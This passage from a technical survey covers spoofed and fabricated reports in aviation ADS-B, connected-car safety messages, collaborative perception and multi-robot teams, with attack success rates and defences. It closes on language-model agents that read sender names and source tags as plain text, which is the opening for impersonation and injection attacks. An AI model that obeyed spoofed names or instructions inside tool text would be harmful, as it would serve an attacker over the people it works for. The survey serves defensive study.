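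The difference between a message's arrival times at two stations narrows the aircraft's position to a curved surface. Each extra station adds another surface, and four well-placed stations are generally enough to fix the position in three dimensions. The sending time cancels out, so a single transmitter cannot fake the result by sending earlier or later. If the message describes a ghost aircraft, the arrival times give the position of the attacker's transmitter instead. An attacker with several coordinated transmitters could fake a position more successfully, but would need to control what each station receives.

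Multilateration also helps when an aircraft's own GPS is spoofed. On 9 March 2025, a small Embraer jet near Kaliningrad lost its GPS position, appeared to jump into Kaliningrad and later returned to its true track. Lo and colleagues filled part of the gap with positions that the tracking company FlightAware had calculated from signal arrival times. The jet had turned slightly during the gap, so a straight line between the good positions on either side would have been wrong.

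The method needs several stations within range, all with closely matched clocks, since an error of one microsecond corresponds to 300 metres of signal path. These requirements are hard to meet over oceans. Satellites can pick up ADS-B there, but according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, current satellite systems cannot independently verify the reported position. An EU project called SATERA is developing a way to do this using the signal's arrival times at several satellites.

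Radar can also check a broadcast position. Primary radar sends out a pulse and times the echo from the aircraft's body, so an echo that returns after one millisecond comes from 150 kilometres away. A ghost aircraft returns no echo. Secondary radar queries the aircraft's transponder, then calculates the distance from the reply's delay and the direction from the antenna's orientation. Neither relies on the aircraft's GPS position. But authorities adopted ADS-B partly to save money on radar, and they lose some of that saving if they keep radar to check it.

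European researchers have built some of these checks into ground stations. SESAR's *Security Assessment for Prototype First Iteration* describes a prototype that flags false aircraft, partly by measuring the direction a signal comes from. US monitoring of interference is less advanced. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), from the US government's audit office (GAO), found in November that the Federal Aviation Administration could not detect spoofing as it happened and investigated only after someone reported it, a limitation officials blamed on budget constraints.

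### Fitting authentication into 112 bits

Many places lack the equipment for the location checks, which is one reason to authenticate the broadcasts themselves, as road vehicles do with their safety messages. The main obstacle is the size of the signatures. A typical digital signature takes 512 bits, more than four times the length of an entire ADS-B message, and the radio channel is already nearly saturated in some regions.

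A message authentication code is much shorter, but every receiver that held the shared key could forge reports. Moskowitz, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *ADS-B Authentication*, propose to solve this with a method called TESLA, in which the aircraft reveals each key only after it has finished using it:

1. Before the flight, the aircraft picks a random final key, K_N, and works backwards with a one-way function F, so that K_(i−1) = F(K_i). It signs the first key in the chain, K₀.
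2. During time interval i, it adds a code made with the still-secret K_i to every report. Receivers store the reports.
3. It then broadcasts K_i. Receivers check that F(K_i) equals the previous key, which shows that the new key belongs to the same chain, and use it to check the stored reports.

An attacker also learns K_i at this point, but receivers reject any report that uses a key already due for release, which requires reasonably accurate clocks. The code is 28 bits long, so a random guess has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing.

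Receivers cannot check a report until its key is released. The draft generally puts this delay at 5 seconds, but its discussion of attacks on late keys gives 0.5 seconds. An airliner at 900 kilometres an hour covers 1.25 kilometres in 5 seconds, so a controller would have to either act on an unchecked report or work with an old one.

*SOS* (2018) proposed sending codes and keys in extra messages of a type that the standard had reserved for future use. This keeps the existing message format but adds traffic to a crowded channel. Moskowitz and colleagues, building on *CABBA* (2023), instead use phase overlay, which stores extra bits in the phase of the radio wave. The same transmission can carry about three times as much information, and older receivers can still read the original 112 bits.

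Key distribution is harder because every aircraft needs a certificate that links its public key to its address, and every receiver needs a way to check it. In the proposal, countries issue the certificates under a common policy from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Even a shortened certificate is 1,012 bits long and takes seven overlay messages to send, including one for error correction. Receivers with an internet connection can download the full version. Others would need to store up to 55,296 certificates by the draft's estimate, though the multiplication shown there gives only 4,608. At 800 bytes each, even the larger number would take up about 44 megabytes.

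Old equipment is another obstacle. The CABBA team tested two commercial receivers, one of them certified for aviation, with the manufacturers Collins Aerospace and Bombardier. Both receivers could still read ordinary messages when the overlay was present. Moskowitz and colleagues expect a software update to be enough for much modern equipment, but say older units in small aircraft would probably need replacing. They therefore propose a gradual changeover in which aircraft send both kinds of message.

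As long as receivers accept unsigned reports from old aircraft during the changeover, an attacker can give a ghost the address of an old aircraft and leave out the code. A receiver could refuse unsigned reports under the address of any aircraft known to have the new equipment. This would protect those aircraft from impersonation but would not stop every ghost.

A system adopted now might also need replacing before long. According to Moskowitz and colleagues, none of the signature methods that NIST has approved to withstand quantum computers produces signatures small enough to send over ADS-B. Ground stations could fetch the larger signatures online, but their draft has no clear solution for aircraft that receive reports directly from each other.

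### Where the standards stand

Phase overlay has been in the ADS-B standard since December 2020. After flight tests at Bordeaux in January 2022, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Phase Overlay for ADS-B* rated it at technology readiness level 6 out of 9, meaning it had worked in realistic conditions, and recommended further work on authentication. The European project that followed includes an initial system for distributing keys and aims for level 4, a laboratory-tested design, according to its CORDIS entry.

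Authentication is still a proposal. The project presented its design on 18 February 2026 to a joint meeting of RTCA and EUROCAE, which write the technical standards in the US and Europe. The minutes from RTCA (2026) record no decision, and the US committee had no chair at the time. EUROCAE (2026) announced changes to the European standard that month, and the main one corrected a message about traffic services. The draft by Moskowitz and colleagues, dated 21 August 2026, is a work in progress that expires in February 2027 unless they renew it.

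The February meeting also discussed a separate proposal that would do more for deceived aircraft. It would add a field in which an aircraft reports interference with its satellite navigation. Many airliners already detect false GPS signals, so they could use the field to warn receivers not to rely on their broadcast positions. The committees have not yet decided what the field should contain. If it needs a new type of message, ICAO would have to update its international standards first.

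## Road vehicle safety messages: signed reports with stated accuracy

Connected cars broadcast much the same information as aircraft, but they sign it. Each car reports its position, speed and heading several times a second so that nearby vehicles can warn their drivers or brake. The European version of this report is the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM), and the US version is the Basic Safety Message (BSM). A newer European format, the Collective Perception Message (CPM), lets a car also report objects its sensors detect, such as a pedestrian hidden from the car behind.

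### What a car reports

A simplified message from a car on a motorway might look like this:

```
station:     48213
time:        14:02:10.300
position:    latitude and longitude, within 2.0 m
speed:       27.0 m/s, within 0.3 m/s
heading:     92.0°, within 0.5°
signer:      short hash of the car's current certificate
signature:   covers the report and the time
```

Each "within" is a confidence field. The European standards body ETSI defines these fields in its data dictionary, the *ITS CDD*. The true value should lie inside the stated range 95% of the time. For heading, the car sends the range in tenths of a degree, as a whole number from 1 to 125. It sends 126 if the range is wider than 12.5° and 127 if it has no estimate. For position, ETSI uses an ellipse, since a car may know its position more precisely in one direction than in another.

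ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023) requires a car reporting an object it has seen to give a 95% range for each value it includes for the object's position and motion. The car can add probabilities for the object's type, such as 70% passenger car and 30% light truck. It can also state how reliably it detects objects and empty space in a whole region.

An optional score from 0 to 15 sums up how well the car has perceived an object. The car calculates it from three ratings, each also from 0 to 15:

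- The age rating gains one point for every 100 milliseconds that the car has known about the object.
- The confidence rating is 15 times a running average of the detection system's confidence, rounded down. The average after each measurement is αc + (1 − α) × the previous average, where c is the latest confidence and α sets how much the latest value counts.
- The success rating works the same way, with c set to 1 if the sensors found the object and 0 if they missed it.

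The score is a weighted average of the three ratings, rounded down. Suppose the weights are equal and a car has tracked a pedestrian for 300 milliseconds, with an average confidence of 0.8 and no missed detections. The ratings are 3, 12 and 15, so the score is 10.

### From signing to braking

The signature depends on a certificate, which ETSI calls an authorization ticket. Both the European and the US systems use the message structure in IEEE 1609.2, a US standard. A message passes through these steps:

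1. The car puts its measurements and their confidence values into the message, then adds the time and a code for the type of message.
2. It signs all of this with the private key for its current ticket. It attaches either the ticket or a short hash that identifies it.
3. The receiver checks the signature with the public key in the ticket. It also checks that a recognised authority issued the ticket and that the ticket is still valid.
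4. The receiver checks that the ticket allows its holder to send this type of message. ETSI requires it to discard a CPM that fails this check.
5. The receiver checks whether the content is believable, then passes it to the software that decides whether to warn the driver or brake.

The signature covers the confidence values, so a relay cannot change "within 2 m" to "within 20 m" unnoticed. But van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues (2016) point out in a survey of the field that certificates exclude only attackers without a valid key.

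### Certificates that change

If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with enough roadside receivers could follow it around a city. Cars therefore carry several certificates under different pseudonyms and switch between them. *Misbehaviour detection in V2X communications* describes the North American system for issuing them, designed to authenticate messages without exposing drivers' identities. Other numbers in the message have to change too, or they would link the old pseudonym to the new one. When a car switches, ETSI requires it to assign a new random number to every object it is reporting.

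The switch also erases the sender's track record, so a receiver cannot learn which cars habitually overstate their accuracy or set a separate confidence cap for each one, as the fire panel did for its sensors. A driver meets most other cars for only a few seconds, under names they may never use again. The receiver can still apply one cap to all cars, for example by never treating a position as accurate to better than a metre.

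Pseudonyms also make a Sybil attack possible with genuine certificates. If a car holds 20 certificates that are valid at the same time, an attacker who controls it can sign a message with each one and report 20 stationary cars across a motorway. Every signature is valid, and receivers can't tell from the certificates that they all belong to one car. If receivers took a majority vote on whether the road was blocked, the attacker would outvote 19 honest cars.

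The issuing authority can limit the attack by making fewer tickets valid at once. If their validity periods never overlap, the attacker has only one name at a time. But honest cars then have to switch on a fixed schedule, even on an empty road where an observer can easily match the old name to the new one. Alternatively, a secure chip in the car could block signing with two tickets during the same period, which works until an attacker bypasses the chip.

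Revocation limits how long the attack can last. If the authority stops issuing tickets to the car, the attacker can still use the tickets already stored there until they expire. Short-lived tickets shorten this period, but honest cars then have to collect new ones more often. The authority can also publish a list of revoked tickets, but this protects only receivers that have the latest list. The list has to identify all 20 tickets, or the attacker can keep using any that it leaves out.

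Before any of this can happen, someone has to notice the false messages and report them. *Misbehaviour detection in V2X communications* calls this part of the North American system relatively undeveloped. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) has since set a standard format for US reports. In Europe, ETSI published a new version of its reporting standard in January 2026. Under that standard, a sender is misbehaving if it sends false or misleading messages with valid certificates, whether the cause is an attack or a fault.

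A car that suspects another sends the original message and its ticket to a central misbehaviour authority. To protect privacy, the authority must not be able to link a ticket to a car's long-term identity, so revocation requires help from other parts of the certificate system. Reporting does not happen in real time, and cars do not wait for a decision. Revocation can therefore protect drivers who meet the attacker later, but a driver who has just received a false message has to rely on their own car's checks.

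### Checking the content

ETSI groups these checks into five classes by what the message contradicts, and the classes differ in how much a report can prove to the authority.

| Class | The message conflicts with | Example | What the authority can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic plausibility | An impossible speed | The fault, from the signed message |
| 2 | Earlier messages of the same type from the same sender | A sudden jump in position | The fault, from the signed messages |
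| 3 | Knowledge of the surroundings, such as a map | A car at open-road speed inside a building | The fault, if the map is right |
| 4 | The receiver's own sensors | A stated speed that differs from the measured one | Only that the receiver claims a different measurement |
| 5 | Other types of message, or other senders | Two cars in the same place | The conflict, but often not which car is wrong |

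Class 4 is the most useful to the receiver, because an attacker cannot change what the receiver's radar measures by altering a message. It is also the hardest to prove to anyone else, because an attacker could invent a radar reading to accuse an honest car and sign the accusation with a valid ticket. Class 2 checks become harder when the sender changes pseudonym. ETSI (2023) designed its interoperability tests for the first two classes only.

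*Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting* (2021), from the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, a group of European vehicle makers and suppliers, lists checks that a receiver can run on messages. For example, the receiver can reject a position beyond its radio range or look for cars that suddenly appear nearby. It can also use a Kalman filter to predict a car's next position and speed from its earlier messages, then compare the prediction with the next message.

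Researchers often test such checks on VeReMi, a public dataset of simulated traffic in which every false message has a label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses five types of attack from it. They differ greatly in how easily a receiver could spot them:

| Attack | What could give it away |
|---|---|
| The same position every time | The car reports a speed but never moves |
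| A random position every time | It jumps further than a car could travel |
| A random speed every time | The speed does not match the distance between positions |
| The true position plus a fixed offset | A map or the receiver's own sensors, since the messages agree with one another |
| True values sent late | An old timestamp or the receiver's own sensors; at 30 metres per second, a one-second delay puts the car 30 metres behind its true position |

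An overall detection rate on such a dataset depends heavily on the mix of attacks. A detector that caught every case of the first three attacks and none of the last two would score 60% if all five were equally common, but zero against an attacker who always used a fixed offset.

A detection rate also doesn't show how much harm the missed messages would do. A successor dataset, VeReMi NextGen, contains 15 types of attack on CAMs, according to *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (November 2026). The dataset adds the attacks to messages that were already recorded, so no car in the recording brakes or swerves in response. That paper instead runs the attacks in a simulation where cars can react, and records their software's decisions and the effects on traffic.

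### Honest errors and deliberate lies

Early checks ignored the confidence values. *CaTch* (2019) introduced checks that use them. Each check gives a number between 0, for a certainly false message, and 1, for one with no sign of misbehaviour, rather than a pass or fail. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium reports that this improves detection.

Using the stated accuracy helps a check avoid flagging honest cars with poor satellite reception. Suppose your car's radar puts the car ahead at 50 metres, within 4 metres, while that car reports its own position to within 10 metres. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the readings should agree to within √(4² + 10²) = 10.8 metres in 95% of cases. A check that ignored the stated 10 metres and allowed a difference of only 4 metres would flag about 47% of these honest messages, compared with 5% for a check that allowed 10.8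 metres.

A liar can take advantage of the same tolerance by stating a wide range. To see how much this helps, let R be the radar's 95% range and S the range that the sender states. Your car rejects a report if it differs from the radar by more than √(R² + S²). Otherwise, it combines the two readings, weighting each by one over the square of its range. A report that differs from the radar by D then moves the combined estimate by

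D × R² / (R² + S²).

The largest D that passes is √(R² + S²), so the most an attacker can move the estimate is R² / √(R² + S²). With R at 4 metres and the radar reading exactly right, the results are:

| Range the attacker states | Largest lie that passes | Resulting error in your car's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 4.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 4 m | 5.7 m | 2.8 m |
| 10 m | 10.8 m | 1.5 m |
| 40 m | 40.2 m | 0.4 m |

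The attacker does best by claiming near-perfect accuracy and telling a small lie. Even then, the error cannot exceed 4 metres, the radar's range. As with the fire panel, repeating the message helps the attacker only if your car counts the repeats as new evidence.

The calculation also shows how a receiver could misuse the confidence field. If your car uses the stated range to decide whether to accept a report, but then treats the reported position as exact, an attacker who states a range of 40 metres can introduce an error of 40 metres. A receiver that relaxes its check when the stated range is wider also has to give the report less weight.

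The limit comes from the radar and doesn't depend on the attacker stating its accuracy honestly. If the other car is around a corner, your radar has no reading, so R is effectively infinite and your car has no measurement to weigh against the lie. An honest report would also be most useful in this situation. Stated confidence therefore helps a receiver handle honest errors, but it protects against a lying insider only as far as the receiver has independent evidence.

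The 0-to-15 score for perceived objects has the same weakness, since the sender calculates it. With equal weights, an attacker who invents a pedestrian can claim perfect detection from the start, which gives the invented pedestrian a score of 10, the same as the real one in the earlier example. If the attacker repeats the claim for a second and a half, the score reaches 15.

### Objects that are not there

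An insider can lie about more when cars also report other objects. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested this in the most detailed study of the problem, *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023), presented at USENIX Security in 2024. Their attacker has valid credentials and controls one participating car, including its sensors and software. The attacker can't break the encryption or signatures, but can change the data before the car signs it.

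Cars can share what they see in three forms. They can send raw points from their lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They can send features, the intermediate output of the neural network that detects objects. Or they can send a list of detected objects, each with a position, a size and a confidence score, much like a CPM.

Inventing a finished object is easy because the attacker only has to add it to the list. To fake a car in raw points, the attacker works out where its laser pulses would have hit the imaginary car and moves the points there. To hide a real car, it covers the car with points in the shape of an object that the victim's software fails to recognise. To alter features, the attacker uses its own copy of the neural network to calculate which changes will make an object appear or disappear. It prepares each attack one lidar frame ahead, and the calculation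 takes 89 milliseconds on average, within the 100 milliseconds between frames.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 300 scenarios in which the attacker invented an object and 300 in which the attacker hid one, each with three to five connected cars. They also built a defence. The table gives the results, including the confidence score for an object at the target location after the attack.

| Data shared | Attacker's aim | Success | Confidence score | Attacks detected |
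|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | Invent a car | 86.0% | 0.38 | 83.8% |
| Raw points | Hide a car | 87.3% | 0.03 | 81.2% |
| Features | Invent a car | 90.0% | 0.71 | 83.4% |
| Features | Hide a car | 99.3% | 0.01 | 83.6% |
| Finished objects | Invent a car | 98.7% | 0.99 | 80.8% |
| Finished objects | Hide a car | 0.3% | 0.53 | Not tested |

The success rates for invented cars are somewhat generous, because any overlap between the detected object and the target location counted as a success. An attacker who sends finished objects can state any confidence score. If the attacker sends raw points or features instead, the victim's own software calculates the score, but it does so from the attacker's data, so moving the calculation to the receiver doesn't make the score trustworthy.

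The last row shows one advantage of sharing finished objects. An attacker that leaves a car off its own list can't remove it from anyone else's, so the attack almost always fails if an honest car can see the omitted car. When cars share raw points or features instead, the data goes into a single calculation, where false data from one car can cancel out true data from another.

The team also recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, and replayed the attacks on that data using Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one scenario, a fake car appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped for it. In another, the attacker hid an approaching car for the first 45 frames. It reappeared in the last five, too late for Apollo to avoid a collision.

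In this defence, each car shares a map that divides the road into free, occupied and unknown areas. The receiver raises an alarm if the combined data shows a car in a space that an honest vehicle can see is free, or if an occupied area contains no detected object. Each map is about 10 kilobytes, and the whole check takes 92 milliseconds. In the Mcity scenarios, the defence gave at least 1.5 seconds' warning before a collision or hard braking.

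Zhang and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 91.5% with 3% false alarms, but rates between 81% and 84% for individual attacks. The lower figures include attacks that failed, which may explain part of the difference. False alarms ranged from 2.0% to 5.6% in the tests with cars and rose to 14.5% for invented pedestrians, because small errors in the maps matter more for small objects.

The defence works only if at least one honest car can see the place in question. In the simulations, honest cars could see 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim, but every scenario had several connected cars. On a quiet road, the victim and the attacker may be the only connected cars.

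An earlier defence had cars vote on whether shared objects were real. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can defeat it by sending false data only to the victim and true data to everyone else. The traitorous commander in the Byzantine generals problem uses the same method. Forwarding the signed messages would expose the attack here too, but the cars would have to forward them within a fraction of a second to prevent a crash.

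More recent attacks are harder to detect. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes one that makes small changes to the shared data. It succeeded 75% to 94% of the time under a stricter test, which requires the false object and its target to overlap by more than half of their combined area. Existing defences caught fewer than 13% of these attacks. A new defence, PoseGuard, focuses on objects that affect the car's next move and caught 58% to 84% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

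That rate could be a serious problem on the road. If it applied separately to each of the ten lidar frames a second, a car would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. The car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but at 30 metres per second it would travel 3 metres during each extra frame.

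## Robot teams that check identity from radio signals

Robots often join and leave a team during a job, so there may be no authority to issue them certificates. An attacker can then invent as many team members as it likes. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) explains why this is so hard to prevent when computers know each other only through messages. Robots within radio range also have some information about the direction each signal comes from.

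### One attacker with many names

Without a trusted issuer, a receiver has two ways to decide whether a new name belongs to a separate machine. It can test the name directly, or it can rely on names it has already accepted.

In a direct test, the receiver gives each name a task that one machine could not do for several names at once. For example, the receiver picks a random number y and asks for an x and a z such that the hash of x, y and z ends in n zeros. Finding x and z takes a long search, but the receiver can check them with one calculation. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as 50 members. The receiver also has to test every name at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can use one computer to pass the test under any number of names, one after another.

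Letting accepted members vouch for new names is no safer. If a receiver accepts any name that three accepted members vouch for, three attackers can vouch for any number of invented names. If 30 honest members run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can pass as 10 members.

Douceur concludes that large networks need some central authority, even if it is only the body that assigns internet addresses. He leaves direct physical links between machines out of his argument because a link would help identify the machine at the other end.

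### A fingerprint from the signal's directions

*Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) uses radio signals as this kind of physical evidence. In its setting, drones serve ground robots that broadcast their positions. A hostile ground robot invents other robots around it to draw the drones away from the real ones.

A radio signal usually reaches a drone by several paths. It might arrive directly from 40° and also from 60° after bouncing off a wall. The drone measures how much power arrives from each direction, and this pattern serves as a fingerprint. The fingerprint is harder to fake than the name in a message, because a sender cannot easily control how its signal bounces around the room. If messages under several names share a fingerprint, they probably come from one transmitter.

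Measuring the direction of a radio signal normally takes a large array of antennas, which a small drone cannot carry. Instead, the drone spins in place with two ordinary Wi-Fi antennas and combines the measurements it takes as it turns. It uses the ratio between the signals at the two antennas. If an attacker doubles its transmitting power to look like a different robot, both signals double and the ratio stays the same.

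### From fingerprint to weight

The drone gives each ground robot i a weight between 0 and 1:

α_i = β_i × (1 − γ_i1) × (1 − γ_i2) × …

Here β_i measures how well robot i's reported position fits the direction of its signal, and γ_ij measures how closely its fingerprint matches robot j's. The product is over all robots j other than i.

Both measures allow for noise. The score for an angular difference x is the smaller of 1 and e^(−x²/2s²)/s, where s is the standard deviation of the error in x, in radians. In the experiments, each measured direction had a typical error of 0.7°, so the difference between two of them had an error of about 1°. With that error, two directions less than 2.8° apart score 1, a perfect match, and directions 4° apart score about 0.02.

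Suppose an attacker sends messages as A and B, and an honest robot C is elsewhere. A and B have the same fingerprint, so γ_AB is close to 1 and both weights are close to 0. The attacker therefore loses even the one vote it would have had under a single name. If C has a β of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.02 to each of the others, its weight is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.91. But small similarities compound, so an honest robot with 50 neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.02 to it, could not have a weight above 0.36.

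In these robot teams, the receiver calculates the weight from evidence that is hard for the sender to manipulate, whereas the sender of an ADS-B message or a car's safety message fills in its own confidence field. The weight describes the sender, though, and doesn't show whether anything in a message other than the reported position is true.

Suppose two honest robots stand at 0 and 2 metres along a corridor, and an attacker invents six more at 10 metres. A drone that hovers at the average position goes to 7.75 metres instead of 1 metre. With weights of 0.95 for the honest robots and 0.02 for the invented ones, it goes to about 1.5 metres. Dropping every robot with a weight below 0.5 would take it to exactly 1 metre, but an honest robot that scored 0.49 would get no service. Gil and colleagues use the weights directly for positioning and a cut-off for deliveries, because a drone must either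 visit a customer or skip them.

They prove that the expected weight is close to 0 for an invented robot and close to 1 for an honest one, and derive a limit on the average distance that invented robots can pull a drone from its best position. The proof assumes that signal paths are independent and that invented robots report random positions. These results concern averages, so a drone can still trust an invented robot on a particular occasion. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) points out that radio noise makes such errors unavoidable.

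### Results with real drones

Gil and colleagues tested the method indoors with two drones and ten ground robots. They compared it with a simpler check that uses only signal strength.

| Attacker | Invented robots caught, by direction | Honest robots rejected, by direction | Invented robots caught, by strength | Honest robots rejected, by strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
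| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Changing its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

In the positioning task, an attacker invented six robots alongside two honest ones. Without a defence, the drones ended up an average of 3.77 metres from their best positions. The weights cut that average distance to 2 centimetres.

In the delivery task, the drone would have flown 41.8 metres on average if it had visited all eight reported customers. It flew 20.9 metres with the signal-strength check and 12.1 metres with fingerprints. It would have flown 10.9 metres if it had been told which customers were real.

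### When the check fails

The method works worst in open space, where there are no reflections to help tell two robots apart. In a chamber that absorbed reflections, robots had to be at least 3° apart as seen from the drone, or about 60 centimetres at the 12 metres tested. If they were closer, the drone gave the honest robot a low weight too. An attacker could therefore discredit an honest robot by parking in line with it and the drone. Indoors, reflections let the drone tell the two apart even when they were exactly in line.

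A single drone also can measure the direction of a signal but not the distance to its source. A robot can therefore claim to be nearer or farther along the same line and still get a high β. A second drone measuring from the side would detect the false position. The method also assumes that the drones are honest and that each attacker has only one antenna.

Several attackers can confuse the fingerprints by sharing names. Suppose two attackers share the names A, B, C and D. The first sends as A and B in one transmission and as A and C in the next, while the second uses the remaining names. If the second attacker sometimes sends as A, A's signal no longer consistently matches any other name's. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters*, therefore compare the names' signals separately at each transmission. With four names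 and two transmitters, at least two names must share a transmitter each time. An invented name's signal keeps closely matching another name's, although which name it matches changes.

ScatterID also avoids the need to spin. The receiving robot carries four small tags that reflect incoming signals, so it can fingerprint a sender with one antenna. In tests with two attackers and two honest robots, ScatterID caught 96.1% of invented robots and rejected 5.7% of honest ones. It cannot detect attackers who use only as many names as they have transmitters, because every name then belongs to a real device.

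Cameras can provide similar evidence. *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) simulates drones that divide up a building and share maps. A compromised drone invents teammates that claim areas and report nonexistent walls. Without a defence, this attack left up to 25% of the space unexplored on average, because the honest drones treated it as already covered.

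In one defence, each drone ignores a teammate until its camera has seen a drone at the teammate's reported position, or until two confirmed drones report seeing one there. An attacker defeated this by reporting each invented drone's position as 0.3 metres from a real drone, so that seeing the real drone confirmed the invented one. Matching each drone seen to the name with the closest reported position largely solved the problem.

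Two compromised drones did more damage, leaving 1,386 false cells in a typical honest drone's map, compared with about 60 when there was no attack. Mahesh and colleagues think each probably vouched for the other's false reports, which is the weakness Douceur described.

### Waiting for enough evidence

One radio measurement may be wrong, but robots that stay in contact can collect many. Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, study robots that need to agree on a number, such as a common heading. Each robot repeatedly replaces its own value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours':

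x_i(t + 1) = w_ii x_i(t) + Σ w_ij x_j(t).

Like the generals without signatures, honest robots normally need more than twice as many separate routes between them as there are malicious robots. Yemini and colleagues avoid this requirement by attaching a trust value between 0 and 1 to every message. Values above 1/2 suggest an honest sender. Each robot then gives weight only to neighbours whose trust values over time suggest they are honest.

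The honest robots can agree even when they are outnumbered, provided the trust values are informative on average. According to *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023), a survey of such methods, there is no upper limit on the number of malicious robots. The limits for Byzantine generals still hold, because they apply when the generals have only messages to rely on.

Robots can also watch their neighbours for a while before they start averaging. The longer they watch, the less an attacker can shift the final value. A robot that starts too early may include false values in its average before it has identified their senders, and a later correction may not undo the effect.

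In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026), robots avoid this by trusting nobody at first. For each incoming link, a robot calculates a range that should contain the link's true average trust value, and accepts the link only when the whole range is above 1/2. The range stays valid however often the robot checks it, whereas a standard statistical test with a 5% error rate would let in more and more attackers if the robot repeated it after every message.

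The test used five honest robots that had to agree on a heading and three attackers that used nine names between them. In 35 trials, no honest robot trusted a malicious link. With a permitted error rate of 5%, the honest robots needed an average of 40.3 measurements per link to recognise all the honest links. Lowering the permitted rate to 1% raised the average to 51.1.

An earlier trust-based method needed only 24.2 measurements to classify every link correctly. By then it had let in an average of 70.3 malicious messages per trial, which pulled the final heading outside the range of the honest robots' starting headings in every trial.

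In simulations with 500 honest robots and 500 malicious ones, the new method needed about 91 measurements per link and made no false acceptances. The simulations used trust values recorded in the earlier trials, so they do not cover an attacker that learns to produce more convincing signals.

### Real robots that lie

Counting transmitters correctly does not help if a real robot lies under its own name. The receiver then has to judge the content of the robot's messages or its behavior.

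Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, judge messages by their content. Robots close together see much the same surroundings, so their messages should agree. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how values at different places are related, estimates how closely they should agree. The receiver uses this estimate to calculate the probability that each neighbour is truthful, and weights the neighbour's messages accordingly. The filter made most attackers almost harmless, but it was less effective against those that knew exactly how it worked and lied as much as they could within its limits.

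The approach depends on robots observing related things, which rules out some reports, such as a taxi's position, that cannot be worked out from what other taxis report. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, the August 2026 study of robots with fixed identities, therefore also looks at whether a robot does its job.

The study simulates a fleet of 35 honest self-driving taxis in central San Francisco over two days, with passenger requests based on real taxi data. A central planner reassigns waiting passengers every minute, largely based on which taxis are closest. When a hostile taxi claims to be at a passenger's pickup point, the planner gives it the job and may redirect an honest taxi that was already on its way. The hostile taxi never comes, and the request expires.

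Hostile taxis know how the planner works and coordinate their lies. They target as many passengers as they can, preferring those an honest taxi is about to reach. A single hostile taxi made the backlog and cancellations keep growing. The fleet had little spare capacity, since at least 35 honest taxis were needed to keep up with demand.

The planner estimates trust in two ways:

- **Location:** Each taxi gets a score between 0 and 1 for the reliability of its reported position, based on recordings of real GPS spoofing. The planner averages the score over 67 minutes and removes the taxi if the average is below 0.673.
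- **Behaviour:** Each taxi starts with one good point and one bad point. A pickup adds 0.25 good points. A taxi gets 0.25 bad points if a request expires while assigned to it, and another 0.25 if it should have reached the passenger before the request ended but did not. The planner removes the taxi if good points fall to 10% of the total and the evidence is strong enough.

Either test is enough to remove a taxi permanently.

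An attacker that knows about the location test can tell smaller lies. In the study, some hostile taxis kept their false positions within 10% of the map's greatest travel distance from their true ones, and they still disrupted the service. An honest taxi scores 0.763 on average, and the expected score falls in proportion to the size of the lie. A 10% lie can lower the average by at most 0.076, to 0.687, which is still above the cut-off. The hostile taxi also reports its true position whenever it has no passenger to target, which raises its average further.

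The behaviour test catches such taxis because they never pick anyone up, but it takes longer. A taxi with no pickups needs 32 penalties before its good points fall to 10%, and passengers keep losing rides until then. Using both tests left the fewest hostile taxis in service and gave the lowest overall cost. The behaviour test alone removed no honest taxis.

One version of the planner chose assignments by simulating the next 10 minutes. Its simulations treated hostile taxis as normal ones until it detected them, and the backlog could keep growing even after it removed them. Simulating 20 minutes ahead allowed the service to recover.

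A more careful attacker could stay above the 10% cut-off by doing some of its jobs. Under the scoring rule, each pickup offsets nine penalties, so a taxi with one pickup for every four penalties would never fall that low. The study does not test this kind of attacker.

The location test also needs an independent source for a taxi's true position, which the simulation supplied. The direction of the taxi's radio signal could help establish that position, but only when the taxi is within range of a receiver that the planner trusts.

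## Language-model agents that trust a displayed name

An agent built on a language model usually reads the sender's name as part of its input text. It can't check that name against physical evidence, as a robot can with the direction of a teammate's radio signal.

### Names and messages in one stream of text

A language model receives one long sequence containing its standing instructions, the user's request, messages from other agents, web pages and its own earlier reasoning. The surrounding software tags each part with its source, such as "user" for the person giving instructions and "tool" for outside material. The model should obey text tagged "user" and treat text tagged "tool" only as information.

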